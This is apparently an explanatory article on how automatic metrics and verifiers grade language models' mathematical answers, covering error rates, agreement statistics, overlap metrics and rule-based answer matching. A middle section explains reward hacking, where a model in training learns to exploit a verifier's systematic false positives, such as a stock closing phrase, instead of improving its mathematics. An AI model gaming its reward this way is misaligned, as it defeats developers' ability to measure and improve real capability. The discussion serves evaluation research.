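# Reliability of automatic metrics for evaluating language model reasoning answers

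## Correct answers, valid solutions and the errors a metric can make

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers often test these models on mathematics because mathematical problems usually have objective answers. They gather problems into fixed collections called benchmarks. A single evaluation can produce many thousands of responses, more than people can mark by hand, so developers use automatic metrics for most of the marking. Some metrics are short programs that compare two numbers or two passages of text, and others are language models that mark a response.

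Researchers use a metric's scores to compare models, and developers use them to train models, reinforcing whatever kind of response scores highly. In both cases the metric is a proxy for something harder to observe, and it is reliable to the extent that its scores track that thing. For mathematical responses, that may be whether the final answer is right, whether the derivation is valid, or whether a reader finds the response good. The three often coincide, but a metric built to measure one can measure another poorly.

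### Answer, derivation and the reader's opinion

The final answer is the easiest part of a response to check. A benchmark supplies a reference answer for each problem, which its makers recorded as correct, and the evaluator checks whether the response ends with the same value. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, every reference answer is an integer, so a program can compare two strings of digits. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) calls the share of problems that a model fails by this test its final-answer error rate. The paper also defines a trace error rate, which is the share of problems with a correct final answer where the written reasoning contains at least one incorrect step. Human annotators checked the reasoning because the team had no reliable program for checking intermediate steps.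 The distinction matters because checking the final answer filters out derivations that end in a wrong answer but not faulty ones that end in the right answer, and students who learn from those derivations learn their errors.

A flawed solution can reach the correct answer by luck. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of a student who simplifies a function incorrectly and then looks for its minimum between −π/4 and π/4. The incorrect function happens to have the same minimum there as the correct one, −1/2, so the student's final answer is correct.

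Evaluators must also decide what counts as a faulty derivation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of error behind a correct answer: an error in an exploratory passage, or one that the model repairs before concluding; an error in a supplementary claim; a numerical or algebraic slip that does not affect the requested conclusion; and a real gap in the argument for the answer. A strict grader counts all four, while a lenient one counts only the last. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, which they defined as an incorrect statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Under a literal reading of that rule, a solution that makes a false statement fails even if it corrects the statement two lines later. Two teams can therefore report different rates of invalid reasoning for the same solutions.

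A metric can also target readers' opinions. Evaluators usually collect these as preference judgements, in which a person or a model chooses the better of two responses, and the choice can reflect clarity, tone and length as well as mathematics. Tests of judges (language models that grade or compare responses) differ in whether their labels record preference or correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses both MT-Bench, whose labels record which response human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which response is objectively correct. A judge could agree well with the experts' preferences and still be poor at detecting mathematical errors.

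Many marking schemes combine the correctness of the answer and the quality of the reasoning in a single score. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) marked answers to statistics questions from 0 to 5 on correctness (weighted 40 per cent), step-by-step explanation (35 per cent), and interpretation and reasoning (25 per cent). A response with nothing for correctness and full marks elsewhere receives 3 out of 5. Readers therefore can't tell from a total of 3 whether the answer was right, though a teacher may still find the weighting fair.

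### Two problems and their solutions

Two problems from the appendix of Nagarkar and colleagues' paper show how poorly a solution's appearance can indicate whether it is correct. In both, a language model wrote the "student" solution to be graded.

In the urn problem, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn with three white and three black balls, putting it back each time. The solver must find the probability that exactly two of the first four balls are white. Each draw is white with probability 1/2, independently of the others. There are 6 ways to choose which two of the four draws are white, and each has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The student correctly derives 6/16 this way and simplifies it to 3/8, which equals the reference answer of 0.375.

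In the gambler's problem, a gambler starts with $50 and bets on a fair coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 on tails, until he has $0 or $200. What is the probability that he reaches $200? If y(n) is this probability when he has n dollars, then y(0) = 0 and y(200) = 1. For every amount in between, y(n) is the average of y(n − 1) and y(n + 1), because he is equally likely to have n − 1 or n + 1 dollars after the next toss. y is therefore linear, so y(n) = n/200 and the reference answer is y(50) = 0.25.

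The student's solution also starts from a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, and it looks competent at a glance. The student defines five states, at $0, $50, $100, $150 and $200, and writes a matrix of transition probabilities. The student then solves for the chain's stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next, and gives its last entry, 0.0519, as the answer, which is about a fifth of the true value.

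Nagarkar and colleagues list the errors in the student's solution. Each bet changes the gambler's money by $1, but the solution uses steps of $50. The larger steps could have worked, since by symmetry a gambler at $50 is equally likely to reach $0 or $100 first, but the student never gives that argument. The first row of the matrix does not sum to 1, and the last row sends a gambler with $200 to $0, although the game should end at $200. The starting distribution has two entries instead of five. The five numbers in the supposed stationary distribution add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The most serious error is using a stationary distribution at all, because the problem is about which end point the gambler reaches first.

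A metric that responds to surface form can easily score the wrong solution in this pair above the correct one. The correct solution ends in a different string of characters from its reference, while the wrong one, like its reference, discusses states and transitions. One language model grader gave the wrong solution 3.5 out of 5 for correctness.

### Counting a metric's errors

A verifier is any program or model that returns a verdict on whether an answer is correct. It can fail in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as 0.0519 for the gambler. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as 3/8 for the urn if the program cannot match a fraction with a decimal. Suppose that a verifier marks 100 answers, 80 of them correct, with these results:

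| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 76 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 86 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 (false negatives) | 10 (true negatives) | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 76/86, or 88%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 76/80, or 95%. Neither is very informative alone, because a program that accepted everything would have a recall of 100%, and one that accepted only exact copies of the reference answer would have nearly perfect precision but reject many correct answers.

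Many papers also report a false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines it as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In the table, the verifier accepts 10 of the 20 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is 50%. Those same 10 errors are only 12% of the 86 answers it accepts.

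A verifier's precision also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, marks 100 answers from a weaker model that gets only 20 right, it accepts 19 of those and 40 of the 80 wrong ones. Its precision drops from 88% to 32%, while its recall stays at 95%. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging two rates that don't depend on how many answers are correct: the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The average is 72.5% for both models.

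All these figures depend on whether the metric is meant to identify right answers, which is the usual aim, or valid reasoning. A correct answer reached through flawed steps is a true positive if the aim is right answers but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

### Agreement and ranking

Sometimes the only standard available is another grader's opinion, and evaluators then report how often the metric agrees with it. Raw agreement is flattering when one verdict dominates. In the table above, a program that accepted every answer unread would agree with the truth 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

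κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. The verifier in the table agrees with the truth on 76 + 10 answers, so pₒ = 0.86. It accepts 86% of answers, and 80% are correct. Two graders giving verdicts at random in those proportions would both approve an answer with probability 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688 and both reject it with probability 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028, so pₑ = 0.716. Kappa is then 0.144/0.284, or about 0.51. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed from consideration. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, a negative value means less agreement than chance, and 0, which is the score of the program that accepts everything, means agreement no better than chance.

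Researchers disagree about when to use kappa. Norman and colleagues make it their main measure of agreement between judges and human labels. Collot and colleagues object that it measures consistency between two sources of labels, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the evaluator already knows the truth. They add that kappa also shifts with the mix of answers. In the worked example, the same verifier's kappa falls to 0.26 on the weaker model's 100 answers. Kappa is therefore better suited to comparisons with fallible human marks than to comparisons between verifiers tested on different sets of answers. Consistency also does not establish that a judge measures the right thing. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always chose the first response would agree perfectly with itself on every repetition.

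When graders give marks on a scale, evaluators often use a rank correlation, which compares how two graders order the answers and ignores the size of the marks. The most common in this field is Kendall's tau. To calculate it, evaluators count the pairs of answers that both graders put in the same order, subtract the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

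### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

A metric with known errors can still be useful for comparing finished responses. If two models solve 80% and 60% of a benchmark, the verifier in the table gives them scores of 86% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9, but the better model still scores higher, and an evaluator who knows the error rates can correct both scores. The comparison holds as long as the verifier has the same error rates on both models' responses. Training on the verdicts undermines that condition because the metric then influences the responses.

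Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model solving a problem, the situation is the problem together with the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. In each training cycle, the policy writes several responses, a metric gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more probable. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe the form most used for mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a verifier sets the reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer.

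Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, rates each response against the others written for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, giving them 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted response then counts for about +1.73 and each rejected one for about −0.58. These values are the same whether or not the verifier was right to accept the two responses. As Gupta and Joshi write, the algorithm "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

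If a verifier accepts any response ending in the words "as required", right or wrong, and a model ends one response in a hundred that way, the flaw can add at most one percentage point to the model's score on a fixed set of responses. In training, a response with that ending always earns the reward, so each update makes the ending more frequent. Eventually almost every response may end that way. The measured reward is then close to its maximum, and correct mathematics no longer earns anything extra. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

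A developer therefore needs to know what triggers a verifier's errors as well as how often they occur. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the problem or anything else about the response. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

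The general name for this outcome is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what its designers wanted to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and its proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training, hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

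Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy can avoid reversals only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Over any finite set of policies, less trivial pairs of rewards without reversals always exist. An imperfect metric may well rank five models correctly, because that comparison involves only five policies, but training is not limited to such a short list. However, the theorem shows only that a reversal exists somewhere, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative.

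Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is an older and looser statement of the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the usual wording, that a proxy metric ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target for optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward can break the correlation and leave the policy worse, by the true standard, than before training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) associates the damage with strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy. For verifiers of mathematical answers, Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not reliably indicate resistance to hacking, so a developer who wants to use a verifier as a reward also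 has to test it under training.

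## Word overlap and text similarity with a reference solution

The oldest automatic metrics still in use for generated text score it by its resemblance to text a person wrote. For a mathematical problem, that text is a reference solution, worked out in advance. Researchers developed these metrics mainly for translation and summarisation. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) compared such metrics with human ratings on eleven collections of generated text, from translations to image captions, and found that a metric's value depended heavily on the task. The metrics did consistently poorly on tasks with complex sets of possible answers or a high reliance on general knowledge. None of the eleven collections was mathematical, but a mathematical problem usually has many acceptable solutions, so metrics that reward resemblance to one of them may well do poorly there too.

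### How the scores work

BLEU, a metric designed for machine translation, measures how much of the response also occurs in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the response's n-grams that the reference also contains. BLEU clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" once, clipping reduces the match for the response "the the the the" from 4 words out of 4 to 1 out of 4. A very short response could still score well by including only words likely to be in the reference, so BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, B. If the response has c words and the reference has r, then B = e^(1 − r/c) when the response is shorter, and 1 otherwise.

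The ROUGE metrics put more weight on recall, the share of the reference that the response reproduces. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of each text. Evaluators often take the harmonic mean of the two results.

Embedding measures are designed to match different words with similar meanings. A language model turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore, which uses embeddings from the language model BERT, pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. SBERT makes one embedding for each whole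 text and compares the two.

Suppose the reference is "the probability is 0.375" and anything between spaces counts as a word. The table gives the scores of a wrong response and a correct one.

| Response | Correct? | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU (words and pairs) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the probability is 0.357 | No | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| the answer is 3/8 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

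The BLEU column counts only single words and word pairs because neither response shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so the full formula would give both 0. The wrong response scores √(3/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.71. The correct value alone, "0.375", scores only 0.40 on ROUGE-L, and the brevity penalty reduces its single-word BLEU score from 1 to e⁻³, or about 0.05. But "the probability is" followed by any number scores at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L.

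The way a program splits text into words can make this worse. Common implementations of ROUGE replace everything except letters and digits with spaces, so "0.375" becomes two words, "0" and "375", and the wrong response matches on 4 words out of 5. The same rule deletes minus signs, so −1/2 and 1/2 become identical.

### Why resemblance and correctness come apart

The correctness of a solution can depend on a single word or symbol. If a response copies a 100-word reference solution but changes one number in the middle, it matches 99 of 100 words, 97 of 99 word pairs, 95 of 98 three-word sequences and 93 of 97 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.97, whether the changed number is a harmless detail or the final answer.

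But correct solutions can differ from one another in nearly every word. The reference solution to the gambler's problem sets up an equation for each amount of money, while a shorter solution uses the fact that fair bets keep the gambler's average holdings at $50. The game ends at $200 with probability p and at $0 otherwise, so 200p = 50 and p = 0.25. This solution has no states, transitions or boundary conditions, and it shares fewer words with the reference than the wrong solution does.

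Embeddings help with synonyms, such as "answer" and "probability" in the example, but they are less useful for detecting wrong numbers. The numbers 0.375 and 0.357 appear in similar contexts, so a model that learns from context tends to give them similar embeddings. A general similarity measure also has no rule that 3/8 equals 0.375.

The reference solution may also be wrong. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample problem from GSM8K in which Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 sodas, which leaves 14, but the reference solution adds an extra 3 and gets 25, which leaves 11. A solution that repeats this mistake therefore gains matches at both numbers that a solution with the correct total loses.

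A policy rewarded for overlap in training could also collect much of the reward by learning the stock phrases of reference solutions.

### Human marks on fifty statistics questions

Nagarkar and colleagues tested how closely such scores agree with human marks. They built a set of 2,000 statistics questions and held back 50 for evaluation. Five small open models answered those 50: LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral-Nemo 7B, each before and after further training on statistics material, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained for mathematical reasoning. Several people marked each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, and the team averaged their marks. The models' average correctness mark ranged from 2.5 for the original LLaMA to 4.3 for DeepSeek.

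The team then scored the same answers with BLEU, SBERT and BERTScore, which compare each answer with the reference solution. Three of the models (DeepSeek and the retrained LLaMA and Mistral) also judged the answers. Each judge received the question, the reference solution, the answer and the human markers' rubric. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automatic score and the average human mark, over all five models' answers.

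| Metric | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SBERT | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A tau of 0.11 means that BLEU puts about 56% of pairs of answers in the same order as the human markers, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 52% for BERTScore and 74% for the LLaMA judge. The last two columns show no evidence that text similarity is better at recognising a good explanation than a right answer.

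The judges were far from perfect. DeepSeek gave the 3.5 to the flawed solution to the gambler's problem. It identified only one of the errors, the starting distribution, and its proposed correction was also wrong. It still scored that solution below the correct solution to the urn problem, which it gave 4.5.

The study's small sample, with 50 questions and at most 250 answers, limits what one can conclude from it. Results varied widely between models when the team analyzed each model's 50 answers separately. On the original LLaMA's answers, BERTScore's correlation with correctness was 0.34, slightly above the Mistral judge's 0.32 and far above the DeepSeek judge's −0.05. On the retrained Mistral's answers, BERTScore's correlation was −0.05. Chance explains part of this variation, because two unrelated rankings of 50 answers will often have a tau of 0.1 or −0.1.

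The judges also graded their own answers, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's correlations with the human marks were highest on those answers, at 0.40 and 0.60. Self-grading does not explain all of Mistral's lead over BLEU, because its correlations on the other four models' answers ranged from 0.32 to 0.54. Self-grading may explain more of DeepSeek's smaller lead, since DeepSeek's correlation was close to zero on the answers of both untrained models.

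The team rescaled each metric's scores to match the human scale, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 5. A single unusually high score can therefore push all the others down. This affects the study's other measure, the average distance from the human mark, which was 2.8 points for BLEU and about 0.8 for the LLaMA and Mistral judges. It cannot affect Kendall's tau, because rescaling preserves order. The team also broke ties by adding tiny random amounts to the scores. The judges marked in half-points, so they must have produced many ties. Ordering tied answers at random pulls a correlation towards zero, so this step, if anything, understates the judges' advantage.

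The form of the reference solutions may have put the overlap metrics at a disadvantage. Nagarkar and colleagues print a sample question about testing the thickness of cable sheaths, and one step of its reference solution is worded as an instruction to explain why the test matters for product quality. A good answer would give the explanation and share few words with the instruction. Overlap metrics might do better against reference solutions written out in full, particularly short ones.

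### Where overlap metrics do better

Overlap and similarity metrics work best on short answers. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people rate the correctness of models' responses from 1 to 3, using 15 examples from each of 20 varied language tasks. The researchers then measured each metric's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the human ratings on which of two responses is better or whether they are tied. On the English tasks, ROUGE-L scored 0.75, BERTScore 0.66, and GPT-4 0.81 when it judged responses with the reference answer. Without the reference answer, GPT-4 scored 0.62, lower than ROUGE-L.

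ROUGE-L's advantage came from the tasks with short answers. On tasks with long answers, its score fell to 0.48, behind BERTScore at 0.54 and GPT-4 with a reference at 0.58. These scores are weaker than they look because the human ratings were tied in about 56% of pairs across the English tasks, so calling every pair a tie would score about 0.56 overall.

ROUGE-L's success on short answers is probably unsurprising, since with a single-word reference it gives full marks to a response of that word and zero to any other single word, which amounts to checking for an exact match. The result therefore supports comparing final answers more than comparing whole solutions, and ROUGE-L would still mark a correct mathematical answer wrong if it were written in a different but equivalent form.

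The best evidence on overlap metrics for whole mathematical solutions comes from Golovneva and colleagues. Five expert annotators reviewed 200 solutions that a 175-billion-parameter model wrote for GSM8K problems, rating overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and recording several kinds of error. The researchers measured how well each metric agreed with the annotators using Somers' D, a relative of Kendall's tau that leaves out pairs with equal human ratings. For a type of error, D is the chance that a solution without the error outscores one with it, minus the chance of the reverse. They calculated each metric twice, comparing the solution once with the reference solution and once with only the problem text.

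| Metric and comparison text | Overall quality | Logical errors | Missing steps | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, reference solution | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore, reference solution | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L, problem text | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore, problem text | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

With the reference solution available, ROUGE-L correctly ordered about 80% of pairs of unequal quality. This substantial correlation seems to conflict with Nagarkar and colleagues' results. Part of the difference is statistical, because Somers' D excludes pairs that the annotators rated equally, while Nagarkar and colleagues ordered them at random.

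The problems also differ. A GSM8K solution is a short chain of sums, and correct solutions to the same problem often share intermediate numbers, so a solution that goes wrong tends to lose matches from that point on. Annotators also found a missing step in 81 of the 200 solutions, and these solutions will usually lack words that the reference has. Current models make far fewer gross errors on grade-school problems, so the correlation may be weaker for them. The figure for arithmetic errors is especially uncertain because only 7 solutions contained one.

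Golovneva and colleagues mainly aimed to improve on ROUGE and BERTScore with new metrics, also called ROSCOE, that compare embeddings of individual steps. One of these metrics lowers a solution's overall score if any step resembles neither the problem nor the reference solution. Its correlation with overall quality on GSM8K was 0.81, compared with 0.59 for ROUGE-L. This was the best result from 21 combinations of metric and embedding model, so it may partly reflect luck. The same metric reached only 0.47 with a different embedding model.

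*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) used the same human annotations to test a method that needs no reference solution. The method splits each step into claims and uses a language model to score correctness, meaning whether the step's conclusion follows from its premises and agrees with what came before. A second score measures how much each step helps to predict the final answer. A solution receives the score of its weakest step. On GSM8K, the correctness score had a correlation of 0.36 with overall quality and 0.25 with logical errors, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 for ROUGE-2. This is a weak test of ROUGE, however, because it compared solutions with the text of the problem. ROUGE-2 reaches 0.55 on overall quality in Golovneva and colleagues' results when it has the reference solution, so the comparison with ReCEval would look different if a good reference were available.

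Prasad and colleagues also had a model write 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used metric scores to pick one. The solutions picked with ReCEval were correct on 20.5% of problems, compared with 19.0% for the best set of ROSCOE metrics and 17.3% for the model's single default solution. The gain is small. Later work has mostly turned to models trained specifically to score reasoning steps.

### Errors planted in a copy of the reference

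Overlap metrics appear most reliable when researchers create the errors themselves. Golovneva and colleagues took reference solutions from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, and altered half of them, for example by replacing a number or negating a step. They then compared every solution with its original. ROUGE-L achieved a Somers' D of 1.00 for both replaced numbers and negated steps, which means it perfectly separated the altered solutions from the unaltered ones.

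The design almost guarantees this result. An unaltered solution receives the maximum score because it is identical to the reference, and any alteration loses at least one match and lowers the score. Somers' D ignores the size of the difference. The test therefore shows that ROUGE-L can detect a change in the text. In practice, a metric has to distinguish correct solutions in different words from wrong ones, but the test includes no correct solutions of this kind. ROUGE-L also had a D of 0.77 for grammatical errors, which leave the mathematics intact.

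Even under these conditions, ROUGE-L did not detect replaced or shuffled operations, such as plus and minus signs; its D was exactly 0. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of detecting small changes with n-grams, but ROUGE-L detected the replacement of a single number every time, and that change is just as small. More likely, the program deleted the operators before counting.

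Success on planted errors also transferred poorly to real ones. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned one of their embedding models on solutions with planted errors. On the altered MATH solutions, the step-comparison metric described above had a D of more than 0.99 for replaced numbers both before and after fine-tuning. On the 200 GSM8K solutions with human annotations, its correlation with overall quality fell from 0.81 with the original embedding model to 0.47 with the fine-tuned one.

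Scores from these metrics are also hard to convert into pass-or-fail judgments. Golovneva and colleagues found that altered and unaltered solutions often had clearly different scores within one collection of problems, but the typical range varied between collections. A threshold of about 0.95 that identified repeated steps in one collection would have flagged almost every solution in another, including the unaltered ones. An evaluator would need human marks to choose a threshold for each new set of problems, so an automatic metric would save much less work.

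## Matching the final answer by rules

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a response, ignoring the working, then converts it and the reference answer to a standard notation and compares the two. It takes very little compute and, apart from occasional timeouts, always gives the same verdict on the same input. But every step depends on hand-written rules, which differ between verifiers.

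### Extracting the answer

Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{3}{8}` produces a fraction and `\boxed{}` draws a box around its contents. An extractor searches the response for patterns like these. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rules for numerical answers. The strict rule accepts a number only after four hash signs (`####`). The last-number rule takes the last number in the response. The loose rule looks for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, and takes the last number if it finds neither.

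Suppose a response to the urn problem ends, "The answer is 3/8, because 6 of the 16 sequences have two white balls." The strict rule extracts no answer, the last-number rule extracts 16, and the loose rule extracts 3/8.

Hugging Face's open-source verifier *Math-Verify* tries patterns in order from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression.

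An extractor that is too permissive can credit a model with an answer it never gave. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to classify statements as true or false. When the scoring program found no answer in a recognised format, it took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the response. The untrained model often ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, so the program could score a word from the middle of its reasoning. This distorted the comparison with trained models, which nearly always used the required format.

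An extractor that is too strict misses correct answers, sometimes a very large share of them. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scores the same responses in three ways. The responses come from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which answered each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, eight times. Scorer A looks for a line of the form "Answer: X" near the end and compares strings. Scorer B does the same but also looks for a boxed answer. Scorer C is Math-Verify, which also recognises equivalent expressions.

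| Model | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |

The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but the models had learned in training to box their answers and often wrote only the box. Looking for the box raised the smaller model's score by 59.6 points, and recognising equivalent expressions added another 18.2. The larger model led by 16.5 points under scorer A, which mostly measured whether the models followed a formatting instruction, but trailed by 6.4 points under scorer B.

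### Normalising and comparing

Normalisation removes differences in notation that don't affect the value. Typical rules delete spaces and dollar signs, replace one LaTeX command for a fraction with another, and reduce "x = 5" to "5". Math-Verify can also repair malformed LaTeX, for example by reading "frac13" as 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning these repairs off when the result is used as a training reward, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX.

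A faulty parsing rule can make a verifier accept a wrong answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that a verifier released with the Qwen2.5 models could drop the exponent when parsing a². If it drops the exponents from both answers, it accepts a³ as well as a² when the correct answer is a².

The verifier then compares the normalised answers. The simplest test is whether the two strings are identical. If they are not, many verifiers go on to a numerical test, which accepts a response x for a reference r when the difference is small relative to r:

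|x − r| ≤ t × |r|

The tolerance t is often 0.0001. The last test is symbolic. A computer algebra program, usually the Python library SymPy, subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference. If the difference simplifies to 0, the expressions are equal. The table shows the results of applying each test separately to the urn problem, whose reference answer is 0.375.

| Response | Identical string | Within 1 in 10,000 | Symbolically equal |
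|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3/8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6/16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.37501 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.38 | No | No | No |

A verifier that only compares strings therefore marks 3/8 wrong. To accept it, the verifier must be able to evaluate the fraction, and to accept "37.5%" it also needs a rule for percentages. Math-Verify has such a rule, which converts 10% to 0.1.

The numerical test is useful for rounded answers. The symbolic test rejects 0.333333 for 1/3 because the difference is not 0, but the numerical test accepts it because the difference is well within the tolerance. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27% among the correct answers that verifiers may reject. The first is within 1 in 10,000 of the reference, but the second is off by more than 2% of the reference value, and whether it deserves credit depends on the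 precision the question asked for.

A symbolic equality test can accept wrong answers when a question asks for a particular form. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) includes a problem that asks the solver to factor 36 − 4x² completely, with the reference answer 4(3 − x)(3 + x). A symbolic test rightly accepts −4(x − 3)(x + 3). It would also accept 36 − 4x², copied from the question, because all three expressions are equal for every x.

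### Units, intervals, sets and several answers

Many answers are not single numbers, and their notation can be ambiguous. "(1, 2)" may mean a point or all the numbers between 1 and 2. "5, 3, 2" is the same answer as "2, 3, 5" if the question asks for a set, but not if it asks for coordinates. Zhang and colleagues' program first identifies the answer's type, such as a set, an interval or a vector, and then applies a comparison suited to that type.

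Units often cause matching errors. Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10, and a rule like this lets "$1,599.00" match a reference of "1599 dollars". But the rule deletes units without converting them, so "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from Huang and colleagues, become 3 and 180 and do not match. The same rule would treat 3 hours as equal to 3 minutes. Huang and colleagues also found a rule-based verifier that rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, although the question asked for an angle and the two are equal.

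Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but it deliberately rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face explains that when a problem asks for the solution to an inequality, a model in training could otherwise earn the reward by repeating the inequality it was given. The rule prevents this false positive but also rejects some correct answers. Evaluators who only want to score finished responses can turn it off.

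Answers with several parts can differ in even more ways. One solver writes 1 ± √19 and another lists 1 + √19 and 1 − √19. A reference may say "Any odd number of participants" where the response says "odd". He and colleagues warn that Math-Verify can still give wrong verdicts on problems with multiple answers. Specialised notation also causes failures. Huang and colleagues show a verifier rejecting n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 because the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4". In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model as the judge instead, because rules have difficulty generalising across notations.

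Zhang and colleagues measured how much the rules matter by marking one model's answers to 5,000 MATH problems by hand. Three earlier rule-based programs agreed with the human marks on 86.1%, 86.5% and 92.5% of the answers, while the team's own rules agreed on 97.2%. On another set of 385 school-level problems, most of which the model got wrong, all four programs agreed with people at least 92% of the time. This set is a less demanding test because most wrong answers look nothing like the reference, so almost any rule will reject them.

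### Equivalent answers that receive different verdicts

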